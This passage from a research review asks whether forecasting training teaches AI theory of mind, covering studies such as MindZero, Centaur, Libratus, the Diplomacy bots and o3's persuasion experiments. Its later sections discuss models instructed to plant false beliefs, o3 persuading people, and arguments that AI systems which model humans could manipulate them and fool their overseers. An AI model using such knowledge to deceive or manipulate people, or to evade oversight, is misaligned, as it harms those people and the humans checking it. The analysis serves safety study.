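| Grid world | Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7% | 95.0% |
| Grid world | Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 92.3% |
| Home | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8% | 77.8% |
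| Home | Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 72.7% |

The untrained models did worse than guessing, so part of the gain from training may come from correcting whatever caused those errors. Still, the best small model did better on the home questions than GPT-5.2, which scored 73.5 percent when it reasoned before answering. A slower method that had Gemini 3 Flash work through hypotheses one by one scored 80.2 percent.

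The researchers also used the trained models to guide a helper that fetched objects for someone doing housework. Twelve students did four tasks in a simulated apartment. Compared with working alone, they were 19.7 percent faster with MindZero's help, 2.6 percent faster with the same model without the training, and 23.4 percent faster with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between MindZero and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

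MindZero shows that a model can learn to infer mental states from behavior without labeled examples. Zhang and colleagues also claim that training a model to predict behavior doesn't teach it to do this, but they didn't train a comparison model to predict actions from the same data, so their results don't establish the claim. ToMnet suggests that the claim is partly right. After being trained only to predict behavior, it predicted that agents would act on false beliefs, but it needed further training to state what those beliefs were.

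MindZero's training also relied on a lot of built-in knowledge about people. The planning program or large language model that calculates the reward already contains an account of how goals and beliefs lead to actions, and MindZero learns to work backward from actions to goals and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer needs an assumption of this kind to infer what people want. Without the plausibility term, for example, a model could infer that the person wants every object in the apartment, which would fit almost anything she did.

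An AI forecaster gets no reward of this kind because its training scores only the final probability. Developers could add one by asking a model what a president believes and wants, then rewarding answers that, if true, would have made the president's past decisions likely. This might be harder than it is for household tasks, since nobody has a planning program that models presidents' decisions. MindZero also doesn't yet handle people who reason about each other's reasoning, as presidents and their rivals do.

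### Knowing what someone believes but predicting the wrong action

A model can correctly infer what someone believes but fail to use that belief to predict their behavior. Hu and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but struggled to work out what those characters would do. Yuling Gu and colleagues later found the same gap with a test called SimpleToM.

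Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, tried to close the gap between identifying a person's belief and predicting the action that follows from it. In their example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while Noor is busy. A model may correctly say that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, then predict that she will pour the milk away and start again, which she has no reason to do unless she knows about the switch.

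The researchers had models write an if-then rule before answering, such as "If Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, then she will use it to make the latte." They then rewarded the models for correct answers in the right format. The table shows the average accuracy of five Qwen models on four sets of theory-of-mind questions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.5% |
| No training, but write a rule first | 52.4% |
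| Learn to copy correct answers | 66.7% |
| Learn to copy rules and correct answers | 61.4% |
| Reward for correct answers after free reasoning | 67.0% |
| Reward for correct answers after writing a rule | 74.2% |

Rules helped when models were rewarded for correct answers, but models trained to copy good rules did worse than those trained to copy answers alone. Perhaps the models learned to write rules that looked right without learning to use them.

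This is weaker evidence about the gap between beliefs and actions than the averages suggest. Only one of the four sets, BigToM, also tests the step from belief to action. On that set, the largest model scored 82.1 percent without training, 92.9 percent after training with free reasoning, and 94.0 percent after training with rules. So nearly all of its improvement came from training that rewarded correct answers, and the rules added about a point.

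The reward didn't measure whether a rule was true or whether the answer followed from it. When Oh and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, those from the larger models generally improved its answers. Those from the two smallest models made its answers worse, even though the small models had themselves become more accurate. A sensible-looking sentence about Noor's beliefs is therefore weak evidence that the model used those beliefs to make its prediction, and the same applies to an AI forecaster's sentence about Trump's motives.

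A test of whether forecasting teaches theory of mind should include questions about people's actions as well as their beliefs. A model that gets better at false-belief questions after training to forecast elections and ceasefires may still not use people's beliefs to make its forecasts.

### Centaur: a model of minds or of choices?

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a single network built to predict human behavior. Marcel Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what the participant chose. The data covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices.

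Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than the original Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also beat the models that psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It still did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. In simple economic games, it correctly predicted people's moves nearly two thirds of the time but artificial players' moves only about a third of the time, so it had apparently learned something specific to people. Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of the mind.

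Critics think Centaur fits patterns in the data without working the way people do. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues report that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could match. The reaction-time test is harsh because Centaur was trained on people's choices, not their response times. But the memory result shows that a model can predict people well in familiar experiments without sharing a limit as basic as their short-term memory.

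A model could also predict many of the choices easily from the participant's earlier decisions, which are included in the text of the experiment. For example, someone who has picked the left-hand slot machine eight times in a row will probably pick it again. A model could learn many such patterns without representing why anyone prefers that machine. Psychologists' own models often use past choices too, so this doesn't make Centaur's success trivial, but it makes it hard to tell what the success depends on.

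Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) by changing the instructions. A participant told always to choose a particular option should do so regardless of the rest of the task, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. The forecaster with a table of strikes made the same error when the firm's accounts lost their credibility, because the table recorded what the union leader had done but not why.

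Even if Centaur's supporters are right, we learn little from the model about beliefs like Sally's. Most of its experiments involve gambling, learning or memory, and few require a participant to work out what somebody else thinks. Researchers could use Prakash and colleagues' method to look for such beliefs inside Centaur, but they would first need experiments in which participants have to predict what a mistaken person will do.

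## Predicting people and acting against them: poker, Diplomacy and persuasion

Centaur only predicts what people will choose. Poker players and negotiators also use their predictions to decide how to act, which is called opponent modeling. The last step of the four-step argument assumes that practice at forecasting teaches this skill too. Games are a good place to test that assumption because a program's results show how well it acts, and researchers can measure the accuracy of its predictions separately.

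### Winning at poker without modeling the opponent

In January 2017 a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four of the best human specialists. It beat all four, winning an average of 147 big blinds per 1,000 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Its designers, Brown and Sandholm, explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that Libratus did not learn from records of human play and made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' habits.

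A simplified hand shows how this can work. The pot is $100. A player has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and she can bet $100 or give up the pot. If she bets and her opponent folds, she takes the pot. If he calls, she wins the pot plus $100 with the unbeatable hand and loses $100 with the worthless one. She always bets the unbeatable hand, so her average winnings depend on how often she bluffs and how often he calls.

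| With a worthless hand, she | He always folds | He always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | $50 | $100 |
| Bluffs half the time | $75 | $75 |
| Always bluffs | $100 | $50 |

Her equilibrium strategy is to bluff half the time, which earns her $75 whatever he does, so she doesn't need to know anything about him. If she knew he was timid, she could make $100 by bluffing every time, but if he noticed and started calling, she would make only $50. Brown and Sandholm give the same reason for avoiding opponent modeling: a player who tries to exploit someone else's mistakes becomes easier to exploit. In a real game, opponents can also make many more kinds of mistakes, such as folding hands worth playing, and a player using an equilibrium strategy profits from those mistakes without having to look for them.

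No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve exactly, so Libratus approximated the equilibrium in stages. It first played against itself in a simplified game that treated similar hands and bets as identical. After each hand, it calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, a quantity called regret, and it then chose the actions with the highest regret more often. During the match, it computed a more detailed strategy for the later rounds of each hand as it reached them.

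Earlier programs had refined their play this way by assuming that the opponent would follow the strategy they had calculated for him. This is a crude opponent model, which he can defeat by playing differently. In one small test game, a program that made this assumption could lose 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent, compared with 41 if it didn't refine its strategy at all. With Libratus's method, which is designed to ensure that no opponent gains from the refinement, it could lose only 10. In another test game, however, the assumption worked better than Libratus's method.

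Libratus did use its opponents' behavior in one way, to find and repair weaknesses in its own strategy. The professionals were looking for these weaknesses as they played. Each night, Libratus picked bet sizes that they had used often and that it had handled only roughly, then calculated better responses. Most of these responses were meant to work against any opponent.

Libratus still had to calculate which cards a player might hold after a series of bets, and what its own bets revealed about its cards. But these calculations applied to any opponent, and it could beat four people at a game full of bluffing without a model of how any of them thought.

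### Why self-play fell short in Diplomacy

An equilibrium strategy is safe in this way only in a game between two players with directly opposed interests. In the guessing game, a player who guesses zero can't lose to a single opponent, but would have lost against Nagel's students, who played in larger groups.

The board game Diplomacy is harder for another reason: it is almost impossible to win without some cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. The players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Armies can support attacks by their own side or by other players. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to help.

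Suppose two Diplomacy players would both benefit from attacking a third. One has to attack a province while the other supports that exact attack. Several provinces might do equally well, provided they both pick the same one. A program that practices only against copies of itself will develop some habit for choosing, but people may choose differently.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained at Facebook AI Research using only self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87 percent of the points over 26 games against leading human players, or 78 percent after an adjustment for luck. For the seven-player version, the researchers put one program in a game with six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3 percent. The programs included SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human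 games, and a "human-started" program. The latter was trained like DORA but began with networks that had learned from people, and it kept choosing among moves that people might make.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
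| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly even among programs trained by the same method from a different random start. It had become good at playing with its own copies, and that skill didn't transfer to other groups. The program whose training started from human data did very well among SearchBots, which play somewhat like people, but did badly among DORAs.

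Self-play has also produced programs that beat professionals at six-player poker, so the number of players doesn't fully explain this. Poker players have little to gain from cooperating, so a program doesn't need to learn their conventions.

### Adding a model of human play

A year later Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, introduced Diplodocus, which combined self-play with a model of how people play:

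1. A network studies records of human games and learns to predict the next move.
2. When planning, the program looks for moves that score well but subtracts a penalty for departing from what the network says people would do.
3. It assumes that the other players vary in how closely they stick to typical human play, while it chooses its own moves with only a tiny penalty.
4. It repeats this over many games against itself, learning how good each position is when everyone plays like a fairly strong human.

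With enough planning, the probability of each move a becomes proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is how often people would choose the move, Q(a) is the share of the final score it is expected to bring, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose people hold their position 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent of the time, but attacking would bring an extra 5 percent of the score.

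| λ | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 20% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% |

After the opening turn, Diplodocus modeled the other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and used 0.0001 for itself. It therefore predicted that some of them would miss a good attack because people usually do, but it would rarely miss one itself.

This method is mostly reduced-form. The network maps the board position directly to a move, and everyone can see the board, so nobody can be wrong about where an army is. But the planning step assumes that players want to score, much as Dennett's intentional stance would. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues had earlier found that imitation combined with this kind of planning could predict human moves at least as well as imitation alone, and played much better.

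Diplodocus plans as if its opponents falsely believe it is a typical player and don't know that it always uses the smallest penalty. But the researchers wrote this assumption into the program, and it is the same for every opponent, so Diplodocus didn't learn to work out what anyone believes.

### The tournament results

The researchers tested four programs in 200 games against 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two were versions of Diplodocus, "High" and "Low," with High trained to stay closer to human play. The third was DORA. The fourth, BRBot, was trained to score as highly as possible against the network that imitates people.

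The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games. It adjusts for the strength of their opponents and for the countries they were assigned.

| Player | Rank | Average share of the score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The tournament shows that Diplodocus played at an expert level and that DORA, which had no human data, was much weaker in games with people. It can't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot, because the programs' averages have standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

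The results among programs better separate skill at prediction from skill at play. When Bakhtin and colleagues mixed ten programs at random, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 percent, BRBot scored 18 percent, and an older program that only imitated people scored 6 percent. An imitator may predict people fairly well, but it also copies their mistakes. BRBot had the opposite problem. It trained against a network that made blunders people seldom make, and it learned to count on them. Accurate forecasts of human moves helped only when a program also had a good way of choosing a reply.

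Meta's last program in this series, Cicero, appeared in November 2022 and played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. It used the board and the conversation to predict what everyone would do, chose its own moves, and had a language model write messages that fit its plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. That score reflects both its tactics and its messages, so it doesn't show how good Cicero was at influencing people.

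Researchers built each of these programs for a single game. Much of the later work tests general-purpose language models. These models can already talk to people about almost anything, so persuasion is a natural test for them.

### Persuading a bot and persuading people

In the usual false-belief test, the test-taker is a spectator. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, argue that people use theory of mind mainly when interacting with someone, and that a test should require such interaction. (Acting out real disputes also produced better forecasts than thinking about them.) Moore and colleagues designed a game in which a persuader talks to a target who must choose one of three policy proposals.

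Each of the three proposals affects three things. In a scenario about AI policy, for example, these are safety, the speed of development and public trust. That makes nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C but would choose B if it knew everything, so the persuader can't win by revealing all the facts. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular facts, such as one advantage of A and one drawback of C, without revealing the facts that make B look best.

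In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to find out by asking. The researchers compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders in three experiments:

- The target was a bot that answered questions honestly, never volunteered information, believed every fact it was told, and ignored all other arguments.
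- The target was a person who received a set of values to act on and a bonus for choosing the best proposal according to those values.
- The target was a person acting on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | Condition | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
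| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

Someone who states n facts at random persuades the bot with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that spoil the result, and the second is the chance of then including both needed facts. The probability peaks at 7.5 percent when n = 6. When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than this.

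The reason seems to be that o3 said too much. In the hidden condition, it asked the bot an average of 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5.

The same approach worked against people. In the second experiment, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition and still won half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot, given the same conversations, would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2 percent of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most targets who changed their minds therefore did so for some reason other than learning the right two facts.

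When two proposals looked equally good, some people may have switched to please the persuader, while the bot kept its original choice. People also volunteered information, and o3 sometimes tried to change what they valued, for instance by arguing that strict safety controls can hide problems. In the second experiment, people's choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19 percent of games they were better, so people weren't just being fooled.

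The results with human targets are much less certain than those with the bot. The 94 percent comes from only 18 games. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games in both experiments, mainly because the target's first choice didn't match the values they were supposed to act on. With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed condition.

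### Did o3 lack a causal theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing associative from causal theory of mind. Suppose someone wants to persuade a friend to become vegan. An associative persuader has learned that certain arguments tend to work and uses those. A causal persuader asks whether the friend cares more about animals or the climate, and works out what she would do if she learned a particular fact. The researchers conclude that people can use causal theory of mind, while o3 relies on the associative kind.

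o3's failure in the hidden condition is consistent with that, but its success in the revealed condition is harder to explain. To win there, o3 had to choose facts that would change the bot's decision given what the bot already knew, and it did this almost three times as often as people did. Moore and colleagues say it could have succeeded by matching the proposals to the bot's preferences. But predicting what someone will choose after learning a new fact is close to what they mean by causal understanding. A simpler reading is that o3 could use information about a mind when it had it, and was bad at getting that information or at holding back until it did. They also acknowledge that o3 may have had trouble planning over several steps, or may have expected the bot to be more cooperative.

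When the target was human, people didn't rely much on causal reasoning either. They asked between one and two questions per game, down from six with the bot, and few of their winning conversations would have persuaded the bot. Moore and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning about minds takes effort, so people do it only when nothing easier works.

The experiments also tested only one language model, from April 2025. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had shown the same weakness in the team's previous research, but two models from one company are weak evidence about much newer ones. It seems later training could teach models to ask a few more questions before speaking.

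### Creating beliefs by moving things around

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested whether newer models can influence beliefs by controlling what characters see. In their reversal of the Sally story, a model has to give Sally a false belief by sending her out of the room and then moving her marble. The models could move objects and tell characters which room to enter or leave, but they couldn't persuade anyone by talking. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making one character wrongly think that another knows where something is.

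The researchers gave six models 600 tasks set in places such as a hotel and a military base. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of them and was the only model to outperform the human participants. The researchers also turned each task into a quiz, in which a model read a story where the goal had already been achieved and answered questions about where things were and who believed what. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. It omits two older models that failed almost all of those tasks.

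| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

This is the most direct comparison of the two skills, because both versions of a task involve the same beliefs. Gemini was the best of the four models at identifying characters' beliefs but the worst at producing them. GPT-5 was the best at producing beliefs despite having the lowest quiz score. It even produced the right beliefs in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it got wrong. Perhaps its training as an agent taught it to handle tasks that require action.

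The result for o3 still stands despite GPT-5's success. The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and believe what they see, so the model needs no extra information about what they think. That makes the tasks more like the revealed condition, where o3 already did well. Slater and colleagues also can't rule out shortcuts, such as the rule that people believe an object is where they last saw it. That rule would probably be enough for much of the task, as it would have been for ToMnet in its maze.

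All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging for safety, but the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other leading models. The models had also been told to create the false beliefs, so the result reflects their ability and doesn't show whether they would choose to deceive anyone.

### Is modeling people close to manipulating them?

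*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for building AI systems that don't model people, because a system that models people accurately needs only a small change in its design to manipulate them. If the system's goals are slightly wrong, or its code has a bug, knowing how people think would help it exploit their mistakes and hide what it is doing.

Their other main concern is that human models make AI systems harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and the plans look good to the officials who review them. If the AI has no information about people, the best explanation is that the plans are good. But if it has a detailed model of what officials approve of, the plans may look good without being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers, which makes the grade a less reliable measure of how well the student knows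 the subject.

One reader replied with the example of a police data scientist who trains a regression to predict which crimes will be solved, so that detectives can focus on those. Nobody would worry that this program was close to being able to commit a crime that police couldn't solve.

The regression itself takes no actions, as the reply says, but a burglar who got hold of it could enter different times, places and methods until he found the combination least likely to be solved. Adding a search this way turns the forecast into a plan. BRBot is a real example. Its designers trained a player against a network that only predicted people's moves, and the resulting program outranked most of the people in the tournament.

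But the burglar would need to forecast the effects of his own actions, since stealing a witness statement from the file wouldn't make the witness forget. BRBot's designers avoided this problem because they had the complete rules of Diplomacy and could try out any move in simulation. Nobody can do that with voters or generals, so going from forecasting them to manipulating them is harder than the Diplomacy results suggest.

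DORA had no human data and was much worse at dealing with people, which offers some support for keeping such data away from AI systems. But Libratus had no human data either, and it beat the best players in the world. Withholding human data is a weak safeguard when a system has been given the rules and can win without people's cooperation. o3 had learned from human writing, and in experiments it could persuade people without first working out what they thought. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is harmless because it does badly on tests of theory of mind.

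The concern about checking applies less to forecasting than to designing transit systems, because a forecaster trained on outcomes is scored on what happens, not on whether its probability looks right to a reviewer. The exception is a reflexive forecast, which can affect its own score by influencing the outcome.

### The exchange between Garrabrant and Shah

When Garrabrant discussed the issue in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant's main argument had changed to one about oversight. It might be possible to look inside an AI and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but Garrabrant thought it would be much harder to tell whether an AI thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. The safest rule would then be to keep the AI from thinking about people at all.

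Shah agreed that some tasks bring an AI closer to manipulation, and favored steering AI toward physics and engineering over sales and marketing. But Shah thought the task matters more than the training method. An AI that solves physics problems may need to know little about people even if people help train it. Shah did accept that people who judge an AI's reasoning, and not just its results, also teach it about themselves. This could be most of what a physics system learns about people, but it would add almost nothing to what a marketing system learns about them.

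Shah and Garrabrant both doubted that researchers could build a useful enough AI without human models. Shah preferred to work on better oversight, which seemed much more likely to succeed. He also worried that a very capable physics system could quickly learn about people if it had a reason to. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every approach and wanted researchers to explore both.

On Shah's view, an AI that forecasts elections and wars is closer to one that does marketing than to one that does physics. Rewarding it only for results keeps the judges' preferences out of its training, but the results still depend on what people do. The experiments support Shah's emphasis on the task, but they also suggest that training data matters, since DORA and Diplodocus played the same game and only Diplodocus learned to play well with people.

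Such a forecaster can't answer questions about people's decisions without some information about people, so Garrabrant's rule is of little use for it. The forecaster's developers would instead have to distinguish predicting people from planning to influence them, which is harder. The methods that Prakash and colleagues used to find records of what characters know could show that a forecaster keeps track of what a president has been told. But a system planning to mislead the president would need the same record, so developers would also have to find out what the system uses it for.
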